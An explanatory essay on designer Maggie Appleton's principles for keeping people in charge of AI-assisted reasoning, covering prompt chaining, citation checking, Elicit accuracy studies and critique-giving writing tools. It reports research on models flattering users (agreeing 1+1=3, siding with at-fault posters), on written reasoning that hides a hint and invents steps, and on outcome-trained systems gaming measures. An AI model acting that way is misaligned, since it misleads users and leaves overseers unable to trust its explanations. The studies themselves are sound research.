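# Maggie Appleton on keeping humans in control of AI-assisted reasoning

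## Who Maggie Appleton is and what she means by augmenting thought

Maggie Appleton is a designer, developer and writer who studied cultural anthropology and now builds experimental software with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In her talks and essays she argues that such software should make people better at reasoning while they still do the reasoning themselves. This is usually called augmentation, in which a tool extends what a person can think or do and the person keeps exercising judgement. The alternative is delegation, in which a person hands a whole task to an AI system and checks only the result, or checks nothing. A student can use the same chatbot to augment their thinking, by asking it to criticise the argument of a draft essay, or to delegate, by asking it to write the essay.

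According to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Maggie Appleton*, Appleton graduated from Whitman College and went into illustration and design to pay the rent. In *About*, she lists five years at egghead, which makes courses for programmers, and a short time as head of design at HASH before she joined Elicit in June 2022. Elicit is a tool for reviewing scientific literature. A researcher types in a question, and the software finds papers and copies the relevant data into a table, which can take months by hand. It began inside Ought, a non-profit research lab, and became a company in 2023. Appleton writes in *Leaving Elicit* that she was its only designer and that its monthly users grew from 10,000 to more than 250,000 during her two years there. She left in June 2024 and worked at Normally, a London design agency, until it closed in January 2025. In October 2025, after maternity leave, she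 joined GitHub Next, the research group of GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

For most of the time since 2022, employers have paid Appleton to build the kind of tool she recommends. She knows from practice where people go wrong with these tools. She also has a professional stake in better interfaces, and people in her trade will tend to conclude that a badly used model needs one, while an outsider might conclude that people should use the model less.

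### Tools for thought

A language model is a large mathematical model of text. Companies train it on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web, to predict what comes next in a passage. In her talk *Squish Meets Structure*, Appleton (2023) gives the example of "Rubber ducks are", which a model will probably finish with "yellow" or something about baths. A model uses the same ability to answer a question or summarise a research paper. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. In the same talk, Appleton called language models "potent tools for thought", a phrase that is older than the models.

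Around 2020, makers of note-taking apps adopted "tools for thought" as a slogan, and Appleton thought they had narrowed its meaning. In *Tools for Thought as Cultural Practices, not Computational Objects*, an essay she also gave as a talk in May 2022, she notes that nobody has yet written a canonical definition and deliberately defines the term loosely, as any object, cultural practice, technique or medium that expands human abilities. Her examples include writing, maps, Hindu-Arabic numerals, the Socratic method and Aboriginal songlines, which are paths through the Australian landscape with songs that hold law and knowledge of the land. All of them existed before digital computers, and most are things people do rather than own. She admits that grouping them together is philosophically crude. Head and Metaxa also define the term broadly in *Tools for Thought*, slides for a spring 2026 university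 course, as "things that help us think", and cite Appleton on how much "things" covers.

On augmentation, Appleton and her field most often cite Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined the aim as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", understand it and solve it. He named four means: artefacts, language, methodology and training. In his example, an architect designs a building at a screen while a computer "clerk" draws the hillside, works out when a window will dazzle drivers on the road above, and keeps the lists. Only one of the four means involves machines, which is close to Appleton's point about cultural practices.

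Appleton's definition is too broad to distinguish good uses of language models from bad ones, so she borrowed a distinction from a 2016 Nautilus essay by David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute. Complementary artefacts teach their users, as when an expert with an abacus can eventually put it away and calculate on an imagined one. Competitive artefacts, such as the mechanical calculator or satellite navigation, raise performance only while the user has them. In a later talk version of *Tools for Thought as Cultural Practices, not Computational Objects*, given while she worked at Normally, Appleton illustrated the contrast with a compass and Google Maps. She then discussed Copilot, the coding assistant from GitHub, which later hired her. She said Copilot could be complementary, but the vast majority of uses she had seen were competitive, especially when programmers did not read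 the code it produced. She suggested redesigning it to slowly teach people to think like programmers.

### The three principles, and the third in full

Appleton's design principles come from a talk that is mostly about something else. Appleton (2023), in *The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI*, feared that cheap generated text would swamp the public web and drive people into private chat groups. She first gave the talk in Toronto in April 2023 and went on revising it until November 2024. Near the end she addressed the people in the room who were building AI products and offered them three principles:

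1. Protect human agency.
2. Treat models as reasoning engines, not sources of truth.
3. Augment cognitive abilities rather than replace them.

She called these principles her "first pass" and expected them to change. Protecting agency means the person keeps making the decisions while an AI agent works. Treating models as reasoning engines means giving them small tasks that use material the user trusts and produce outputs the user can check. The augmentation principle is more general than either of these and depends on an empirical claim about what people and models are each good at.

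Appleton said that models are very good at search and discovery, playing roles and characters, rapidly organising and synthesising huge amounts of data, and turning loosely worded requests into structured output that a computer can use. People are good at checking claims against physical reality, long-term memory and coherence, embodied knowledge (what people learn from having a body and moving about), understanding social contexts, and emotional intelligence. In her view, people should therefore use models for "things we can't do, not things we're quite good at and happy doing".

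Appleton based her picture of this arrangement on the work of Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at MIT whose book *The New Breed* compares robots to animals. People have long used oxen and other animals for work that people cannot do, without trying to breed human skills into them. In an interview, Freethink's *Meet MIT’s Kate Darling*, Darling questions why anyone would want to recreate human skill in a machine "when we can create something different". Appleton extended the idea from robots to language models, which she describes as a companion species whose skills complement ours. The comparison is attractive, but it assumes that the models' skills will stay different from ours. Oxen don't gain human skills from one year to the next, whereas companies train each new model to do more of what people do. Darling's question is about what engineers should aim for, so it doesn't show that this difference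 will last.

"Cyborgism", the other source Appleton recommended, has the same difficulty. Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous Janus published it in February 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site with many posts about AI risk. (Appleton said she did not love the site as a community.) The post proposed that AI safety researchers stop trying to turn language models into autonomous assistants. Instead, a person would supply the goals and long-range direction, and the model would supply broad knowledge, speed and unexpected ideas. For example, the person might have the model write many continuations of a text, discard those that drift off course, and continue from the best. Kees and Janus listed what models then did badly, including staying coherent over a long text and staying grounded in reality, both of which Appleton counts among human strengths. They wanted developers to leave these weaknesses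 alone because fixing them would mean building agents that might escape human control, but developers have been working to fix them ever since.

Appleton also predicted that models would raise the minimum standard of writing by helping people with little schooling or those writing in a second language. Among everyone else, she thought, some would hand over too much of the thinking and become more mediocre, because models produce predictable prose by design. Others would improve by writing their own sentences and using a model as a sounding board, research helper, debate partner or Socratic questioner. In ShopTalk Show's *Language Models, AI, and Digital Gardens with Maggie Appleton*, recorded around the time Ought took the name Elicit, she described using models as "rubber ducks", after the programmer's trick of explaining a problem aloud to a toy.

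The talk offers no data for this forecast, and it conflates the quality of the text with the quality of the writer's thinking. In 2023 Appleton could say that models were unable to produce sophisticated long pieces with legitimate citations and original insights, so writers who outsourced their work would publish worse writing and readers would notice. That limit has largely gone. Writers who outsource today may well publish better prose than before while losing the ability to think a subject through, and readers couldn't tell from the text. The outcome also may not depend so neatly on how people choose to use the tool. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that AI assistance helped some readers of medical images and made others worse, unpredictably, a result that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites in a review of human and AI performance. Reading scans is very different from writing essays,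 though, so the finding does not refute her.

### The division of labour in late 2026

Appleton's five human strengths are broad headings rather than tests, so assessing them is a matter of judgement. Some have held up better than others.

As a distinction between people and models, long-term memory and coherence has weakened most. In her talk, Appleton already described prompt chaining, which splits a task into small steps and combines a model with other software, as a remedy for the lack of long-term memory. She also described an experiment in which simulated villagers with a memory database planned and attended a Valentine's Day party. By January 2026, her online log *Now* listed "agentic memory" among the things that filled her working day (Appleton, 2026). Coding agents now pursue a goal through long jobs and keep notes as they work. People still remember their own lives and colleagues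 better than a model does, but coherence over a long task no longer distinguishes them from models.

AI can now check some claims against physical reality, but people still have to check others. In 2023 Appleton could say without qualification that a model has no access to reality. Today an agent can search for a source, run a calculation or test a program and read the result, which covers many of the claims that office workers check. It still can't inspect a wall for damp. In August 2026 Appleton, who had just moved into an old house, hoped that agents would soon research and contact roofers for her, though someone would still have to inspect the roof in person.

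Her point about embodied knowledge has held up best. In the same entry she listed childcare, care of the elderly, home repairs, tree planting and digging reservoirs as work beyond "our current or near-future robots". This is true of current robots for most of that list, but she gives no evidence for her forecast about the near future. Her earlier argument about embodiment has held up less well. In the talk from her time at Normally, she said that language models knew only text, and that they would not recreate anything resembling human problem solving without some grasp of bodies and space. Leading models now take in images and sound as well as text, and they have become very strong at mathematics and programming without having bodies. Whether the way they work resembles human thought is a separate question, and the answer doesn't determine who should do the task.

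A model in 2023 had no social context about the person using it. A current model can reason competently about the family calendar, the emails and the history of a quarrel if it is given them, so the obstacle is now supplying that information. Appleton wrote in August 2026 that a household agent needs a great deal of context to be as useful as a human helper, and that supplying it safely was impossible. The human helper's advantage is therefore more in information than in understanding, and better security would shrink it.

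Emotional intelligence is the hardest to score. Current models usually notice distress or irritation in a message and respond suitably, so it is hard to defend the claim that they are worse than people at this in written exchanges. But much of what Appleton had in mind was not a skill. She said a model cannot hug you, come to your birthday party or tell you about its own experiences. That has not changed since 2023, and it is a good reason to want people in some jobs, though it matters little for tasks like summarising the evidence on iron supplements.

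If the column of human strengths is shorter than it was, it matters whether a person working with a model still does better than the model alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports the broadest evidence on this, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with AI help did much better than people without it (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap between two groups in standard deviations), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (g = −0.23). When the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed the person alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Augmentation in the sense of helping people is therefore well supported. The idea that adding human judgement improves the answer is supported only where people are still ahead or, as the review allows, where somebody has designed the collaboration carefully.

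*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar limit mathematically. It calls a team complementary when the team's expected error is lower than that of either the person or the AI alone. As the AI improves, it crosses one threshold where it can help the person and another where it can replace them. Complementarity is possible only if the helping threshold comes first. The gap between the thresholds depends on how much information the person and the AI share. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps, and it keeps helping until it reaches the replacement threshold. Once the overlap passes one half, more overlap raises the helping threshold and lowers the replacement threshold, so a person who has read only the same papers as the model has little to add.

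This supports the third principle better than a list of talents does. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) repeats a warning from Rastogi and colleagues that complementarity needs a concrete source, such as different information or different objectives, and that nobody should assume it just because a person and a model are working together. Several of Appleton's items can be restated as such sources. For example, the householder has seen the roof, and the researcher knows what the review is for.

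If people keep only what they are good at and pass on what models do better, they will delegate more with each new model, although Appleton's principle was meant to restrain delegation. Her 2023 wording also covered things people are "happy doing", which doesn't depend on ability. The test she took from Krakauer doesn't depend on ability either. Google Maps finds the way better than a person with a compass, but Appleton preferred the compass because of what its user learns. That reason can hold however much models improve. However, the person using the compass may arrive late, and when the task is a diagnosis rather than a walk, someone else may suffer the consequences.

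## Letting people check where an answer came from

Appleton advises treating models as reasoning engines, not sources of truth, because people often can't tell from an answer alone whether it is correct. A more accurate model would not remove this problem. In her 2023 talk *Squish Meets Structure*, Appleton showed what happened when someone kept asking ChatGPT for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. Within minutes it had named three different record holders, with times from just under 7 hours to just over 12. The audience could tell that all three answers were wrong because nobody can walk across the Channel. Medical answers are harder to judge. When Appleton asked GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, about the side effects of magnesium supplements, it gave a plausible list that she was tempted to accept.

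Appleton objected that she had "no way to validate or debug this answer". GPT-4 gave no source, so the list might have come from medical research or from a stranger's blog. She also could not see any steps between the question and the list, so if one side effect was wrong, she could not find where the mistake was made. The objection holds even if every item is right. She conceded that a better method might produce much the same list, but a person could check it.

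### The magnesium question in six steps

Her remedy was to ask how a careful human researcher would answer the question, then build software that follows the same steps. This is prompt chaining, which Elicit called "composition". The models work on trusted material, such as scientific papers, personal notes or a public database.

| Step | What happens | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Software looks for papers on Google Scholar | The search terms and the full list of results |
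| 2. Read | A model reads the titles and abstracts | The same titles and abstracts |
| 3. Rank | A model scores how close each paper is in meaning to the question | The order, including what came last |
| 4. Filter | Software removes papers with few citations | The cut-off and the papers it removed |
| 5. Ask sub-questions | A model asks how common each side effect is, at what dose it appears, and how age and gender affect it | Each answer beside the paper it came from |
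| 6. Summarise | A model condenses the findings | The summary beside the answers from step 5 |

If the summary says that magnesium often causes diarrhoea, a reader who takes a small dose can go back to step 5 and see what doses the trials used. If none used small doses, the citation filter in step 4 may have removed trials that did, because recent papers have had little time to collect citations. The reader can lower the cut-off and run the chain again. With GPT-4's list, the reader could only ask again and hope for a better answer.

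A chain also has more places to go wrong than a single call. Suppose each of the six steps is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and one error spoils the answer. All six steps are then right about 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). If a person checks every step and fixes 80% of the errors, each step is right 99% of the time and the whole chain about 94%. If the same person checks each step only a quarter of the time, the chain is right about 78% of the time. A single call that was right 80% of the time would be more accurate.

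### Ought and the case for supervising process

The idea came from Ought, the lab that created Elicit. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes two ways of getting a machine-learning system to do good work. Developers can supervise outcomes by training the whole system on how good its final results are. Or they can supervise the process by dividing the task into steps that people understand and judging whether each step is the right thing to do. The James Webb Space Telescope is an example of trust based on process. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go on, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

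Ought's main example was someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks whether each one is relevant, well designed and reasonably free of bias, discards those that aren't, and summarises the rest. If nothing is left, they broaden the question and search again. This process is very similar to Appleton's magnesium chain, but better in one respect, because it filters studies by quality instead of by popularity, as hers does.

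Ought gave two reasons for preferring process to outcomes. For some important questions, such as the long-term consequences of a vaccine, the outcome comes too late to learn from. And a system trained on outcomes has an incentive to game whatever measure its developers use, which could be catastrophic once such systems are powerful. The second reason spread within AI safety. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, took up the idea and cited Ought, and that it is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

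Appleton's argument is narrower, and someone can agree with her about magnesium without holding any view on AI takeover. Ought wanted developers to supervise the steps while building a system, and Appleton wants the person who uses the answer to be able to inspect them too.

### Elicit's links and its accuracy

In 2023 Appleton told ShopTalk Show that Elicit was more than 90% accurate on most answers, which was not enough for medicine. Part of her job was therefore to make answers easy to check, and the interface showed users the exact quote behind each one. Elicit now sells a version for systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question by a documented method. In a 2026 announcement, Elicit says that users can click once from any extracted value to the quote, table or figure it came from, and that every decision to exclude a paper comes with a reason and a supporting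 quote. The software also records searches. Users can repeat a keyword search exactly, but Elicit acknowledges that its semantic search, which matches meaning rather than words, is less transparent and reproducible.

Users still cannot see everything. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a review that used Elicit in autumn 2025, reports that the platform chose which language model handled each task and that the reviewers could not lock or override the choice.

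Elicit says it is 96% accurate at extracting a study's methods, participants and interventions. It also cites a randomised trial in which 1.0% of 5,100 data points were hallucinations, about the same as for experienced human reviewers. An earlier evaluation by Elicit, from 2025, found 94% accuracy, but a language model did the marking and agreed with human checkers only 89% of the time, so it could not measure a 6% error rate very well.

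Independent results are lower and vary widely. *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with human reviewers on 602 data points from 43 studies. Elicit got 81.4% right and the humans 86.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues) found that half of Elicit's extractions matched the human's only partly or deviated from it, although another 29.3% contained more than the human had recorded. Elicit did worst in a 2025 test on glaucoma reviews, *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, where 51.4% of its 1,274 responses were accurate, 13.7% were correct but imprecise, 22.4% were missing and 12.5% were wrong.

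Some of this spread probably comes from how errors were marked, since a blank cell and an invented number are very different failures. An average is also a poor guide to any particular cell. In the review of athletes' diets, Elicit and the human reviewers differed on only about 0.9% of fields, but those fields belonged to 3 of the 15 studies.

Reviewers can check everything an AI extracts and still save time. For *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a 2026 review, one of three reviewers checked every extraction Elicit made. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) compared AI-assisted extraction with human-only extraction in six real reviews. The AI-assisted teams extracted incorrect data in 9.0% of cases and the human-only teams in 11.0%, and AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Hilkenmeier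 and colleagues found that whenever Elicit and the human reviewer had extracted the same information, it was correct. They suggest saving more effort by rechecking only where the two disagree, though a person still has to do one full extraction first.

### Models that search and cite for themselves

Someone who asks a chatbot about magnesium today will probably get links with the answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) notes that in leading services the model often decides what to search for and where to attach a citation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that these services give an average of one to eight citations per response, and that only 1–2% of citations are hallucinated. Appleton's complaint that the answer has no source is therefore largely out of date.

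The best argument against hand-built chains is that a designer who fixes six steps in advance limits the system to what those steps can do, while a model that chooses its own steps can change course when a search finds nothing useful. Appleton anticipated this in *The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI*, where she described prompt chaining as a loop in which the model picks its next action and tool, which is roughly how current agents work. Ought also conceded that training a system end to end could almost always improve its score on any one measure, and wrote that structured systems had already lost to end-to-end ones in image recognition and language processing.

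The evidence on accuracy mostly supports the critics. In 2024, according to Elicit, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found that Elicit gave better answers than GPT-4-Turbo, whether they called that model once or several times. By 2025 there was little sign of this advantage. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found that Elicit and ChatGPT performed similarly, scoring between 88.8 and 92.2% on the usual measures, with invented content in 4% of the extracted data. In the glaucoma test, ChatPDF, a rival tool, did better than Elicit, with 60.3% accuracy.

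Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, show that looking things up helps models less as they improve. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judges whether it has found enough evidence, searches again if not, and then answers with citations. They tested it with five models on 2,207 dermatology questions. The weakest model, Gemma 3, improved its score from 76.9% to 85.5%, while GPT-5 went from 92.7% to 93.0%. On questions about cases published after the models' training, GPT-5 gained 3.4 points and Gemma 3 gained 22.7. Looking things up still helps when the material is new, but a current chatbot can do that without a hand-built system like CORA.

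So a designer in late 2026 has little reason to expect a fixed chain to be more accurate than a strong model with a search tool. Appleton's argument about checking still holds, because a model that is right 93% of the time doesn't show which 7% of its answers are wrong. But the argument no longer favours chains. An agent that logs its searches and links each claim to a passage lets the reader check its work in much the same way, provided that the passages support the claims. Often they don't, and the physicians who tested CORA judged that only 60.6% of its cited sources supported its answer. A link to a real web page is weaker evidence than a quote beside the number it is supposed to support.

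### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

In *Squish Meets Structure*, Appleton asked, "If you can't see how it reasons, why would you trust its reasoning?" Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, but this is more text from the model and can omit whatever drove the answer. The magnesium chain, by contrast, shows the search the software actually ran and the list of papers the next step received.

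*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". Models usually chose C and justified it in detail. They almost never mentioned the hint, though they would often have chosen differently without it. In another case the hint gave 4 as the answer to a trigonometry problem. The written steps looked like a calculation, but an analysis of the model's internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 and made up an intermediate value to fit. Models trained specifically to reason mention hints more often, but still not often enough. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that they mention relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

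Written reasoning has some value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that it tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it, but that at other times the model keeps writing long after it has reached an answer. Written reasoning is therefore more reassuring for a long calculation than for a factual question the model could have answered at once.

The same limit applies inside a prompt chain. The chain splits the work into smaller steps, but each call to a model is still a black box. Elicit's extraction tool shows supporting quotes alongside AI-generated explanations, which deserve less trust than the quotes. A reviewer can check a quote against the paper without knowing why the model picked it. An explanation may be a good argument for the extracted value, but it is poor evidence of how the model arrived at that value.

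### Whether people check

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-designed experiment on this point. The researchers asked 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta gave an explanation and whether it gave clickable sources, and every participant saw every combination.

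| What Theta gave | Participants' accuracy when Theta was right | Participants' accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether or not it was right. Sources increased agreement by about 6 points when Theta was right and reduced it by about 10 when it was wrong. But adding an explanation to the sources, as chatbots normally do, removed most of the protection against wrong answers. Even with sources alone, participants agreed with 68% of the wrong answers. The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

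Visible contradictions also reduced over-trust. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers did not assign the contradictions to questions at random, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. This protection will also disappear as models improve, because their mistakes will be more coherent.

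Participants opened at least one source in about 26% of the cases where they could, close to the quarter in the invented example above, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) infers from this that the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than from their content. Kim and colleagues' figures suggest otherwise. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open them, and 19.5% if they had none. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than half of the improvement came from the quarter of cases in which participants opened a source. That share is probably too high, because people who open sources may be more careful anyway. But credible-looking links should make a wrong answer more convincing, so credibility alone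 is an odd explanation for why people rejected it.

More detailed provenance does not always lead people to check more. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested *PaperTrail*, an interface close to what Appleton recommends. It splits a model's answer into separate claims, matches each to evidence in the source papers, and marks unsupported claims and points the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited two drafts written by a model, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations. With PaperTrail, their trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale (Cohen's d = 0.44, a moderate difference), but they kept just as much of the model's text. They also found the interface harder to use. The study was small, and it measured reliance by how many words people changed, so a researcher who checked a draft carefully and corrected one false number would get almost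 the same result as one who checked nothing. Still, participants had about 20 minutes per task, and that kind of time pressure is normal at work.

Appleton's design therefore suits people whose job requires them to check, such as systematic reviewers, better than someone asking a quick question on a phone. But even people who are required to check can still make mistakes. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, read CORA's answer, rate whether each cited source supported it, and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own mistakes but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

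Those 23 losses are closely related to the citations. When CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right, physicians who saw no support for CORA in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These are small numbers, and no group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show that the citations caused the losses. A persuasive wrong answer could have both changed a physician's mind and made an irrelevant source look relevant.

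## Designing AI to question its users

Sources and visible steps help people who are willing to check an answer once they have it. Appleton has also designed software that offers objections and questions, as well as answers, while a person is still working out what to think. *Language Model Sketchbook, or Why I Hate Chatbots* (2023), a page on her site, presents three of these designs. The title overstates her position, since she grants that a chatbot is flexible, familiar, easy to build and often a great solution. But she calls it "the lazy solution" because designers settle on it before exploring what else a model could do.

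### Daemons, Branches and Epi

In Daemons, several characters wait in the background of the writing software. One plays devil's advocate, one gives compliments, one finds evidence, and others condense or expand on the writer's points. If someone is drafting an article that argues for closing the high street to cars, the devil's advocate might highlight the claim that shops will benefit and ask the writer to defend it. The suggestion fades if the writer ignores it.

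Branches is for understanding an issue before writing about it. The model proposes chains of causes and consequences, for example why shops are losing customers now and what might happen if the cars were gone. Appleton found models quite good at this, as long as the user double-checks the suggestions and doesn't "take them as gospel".

Epi adds commands to the right-click menu for text, which a writer can use to have the model criticise an idea, look for evidence, point out an assumption, suggest research questions or rephrase a sentence. These commands run only when clicked, so a writer who never doubts a paragraph will never get a critique of it. Daemons doesn't need a click, but it will sometimes interrupt a writer whose paragraph is fine.

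These are sketches and prototypes, and Appleton reports no tests of whether they improve anyone's thinking. Other people have built on them. The Data Savvy Corner's *Daemon AI Assistants* (2026) presents a working version of Daemons with a devil's advocate, a grammar enthusiast and a clarity coach. Only the devil's advocate questions what the writer believes.

All three sketches put the model inside a task the user is already doing. In her talk *Squish Meets Structure*, also from 2023, Appleton criticised products that offer an empty "Magic AI" box and claim it can do anything. The box has no affordances, the visible features that show how to use a thing, such as the handle on a door, so the user has to work out what it is for, what it can do and how to word a request. She wanted most tools to be "spell-check sized", each doing one job well. Her examples included Google's TextFX, made with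 rappers and poets, which has separate tools for similes, alliteration and so on, and an editor by her friend Amelia Wattenberger that colours a draft by sentence length, mood or abstractness. Wattenberger, in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, compares good tools to gloves, whose shape and material show what they are for. A chat box looks the same as a login form, and every user has to learn separately which prompts work.

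Nothing in an empty chat box suggests that the user might want criticism, even though chat has become easier to use. Smashing Magazine's *When Words Cannot Describe* (2024) quotes one defender of chat, Rabbit founder Jesse Lyu, who said that natural language would be "so intuitive that you don't even need to learn how to use it". Models have since become much better at handling loosely worded requests, which supports his view. Appleton joked in 2023 that the magic box could not bring her a large cappuccino in 30 minutes, but an agent with access to a delivery app can now order one.

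### Bell's essay and Appleton's reply

The historian David Bell emphasized that gap in a New York Times essay of August 2025, which Delight Springs' *A.I. Is Shedding Enlightenment Values* (2025) quotes at length. Bell was answering the idea that AI will bring a second Enlightenment. He argued that readers of an Enlightenment book follow its lead and put their own convictions at risk by trying to answer its questions, whereas chatbot users lead the exchange themselves. ChatGPT had often told Bell "That's a great question" but never that it was the wrong one. Bell wrote that he could ask it to challenge him, "but I would have to ask".

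Bell thought this was natural in a commercial product, which makes money by giving people more of what they already like. He also distrusted how easy the answers are to read. Enlightenment authors wrote dialogues, puzzles and enigmatic novels so that readers had to reach their own conclusions. He concluded that AI can inform, instruct and even comfort people, but cannot bring them Enlightenment.

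On her site, Appleton describes her essay of the same year, *A Treatise on AI Chatbots Undermining the Enlightenment*, as being about "chatbot sycophancy, passivity, and the case for more intellectually challenging companions". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. In her 2023 talk, she had shown an example of ChatGPT correctly adding 1 and 1, then agreeing that the answer was 3 when the user objected.

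Judging by her title and summary, she agrees with Bell's diagnosis but not his conclusion, because arguing for more challenging companions assumes that somebody could build them. Hidde de Vries, a Dutch web accessibility specialist, quotes her without naming the source. She thought that "neither the prompts, nor the model, nor the current interfaces" made AI a good intellectual partner, and said she needed to work on the problem herself.

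Bell's point about commerce is weaker than it seems. Publishers sold Voltaire for money too, and a reader picks a book much as a user picks a question. The bigger difference is that a chatbot may drop its objection as soon as the user pushes back, while a book's objections stay on the page. An article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, replies to Bell that a reader can have the same mental dialogue with an essay written by AI. This is true of readers who already have the habit, but Bell was worried about how people acquire it.

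### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of flattery by chatbots. The researchers gave 11,587 prompts to 11 leading models. On general advice questions, people had endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In one exchange reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and criticised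 the park.

According to the study's summary, models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate for the forum posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The human rate was zero because of how the researchers chose the posts.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Participants received either flattering replies that endorsed their behaviour or critical ones that disapproved of it. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group scored, on scales from 1 to 7.

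| What participants did | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined being in a dispute and read one reply, in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Did the same, believing that an AI or a person had written the reply | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

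The tone of the replies and their supposed author made little difference to these effects, so a less warm tone or an "AI" label is unlikely to protect users. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the flattering model again. This willingness, measured after a single session, is the evidence for "dependence" in the paper's title.

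These experiments compare flattering chatbots with critical ones, but not with having no chatbot at all. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, points out that someone without a chatbot would probably talk to a spouse or a friend, who might be even more flattering. One experiment also told the critical model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of each gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, the critical model condemned people whatever they had done, so some of them may have become more willing to apologise for quarrels that were not their fault.

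The finding that people prefer flattery supports Bell's point about commercial incentives, although incentives don't determine what a company does. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic's classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic has reasons to be lenient when assessing its own product, but the figures suggest that flattery is now concentrated in certain subjects, including relationships, the subject Cheng and colleagues studied.

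### The case for agreeable assistants

Most people who open a chatbot don't want a debate. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, most commonly for purposes such as finding information and getting work done, while about 10% of Americans used them for advice or emotional support. Someone converting a recipe to grams wants the number. Bell himself wrote that clear answers are "entirely welcome" for most ordinary uses. An assistant that keeps criticising people who didn't ask for it will lose them to a more agreeable one, and then it can't improve their judgement.

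This is a good argument against making every assistant argumentative, but it hardly weakens the case for the Sketchbook. Someone who opens a draft in Daemons has already agreed to have it criticized, and can still ask another program about the recipe. Appleton's case for small tools is therefore easier to defend than a general call for more challenging companions, because those companions would have to detect when each user wants a challenge.

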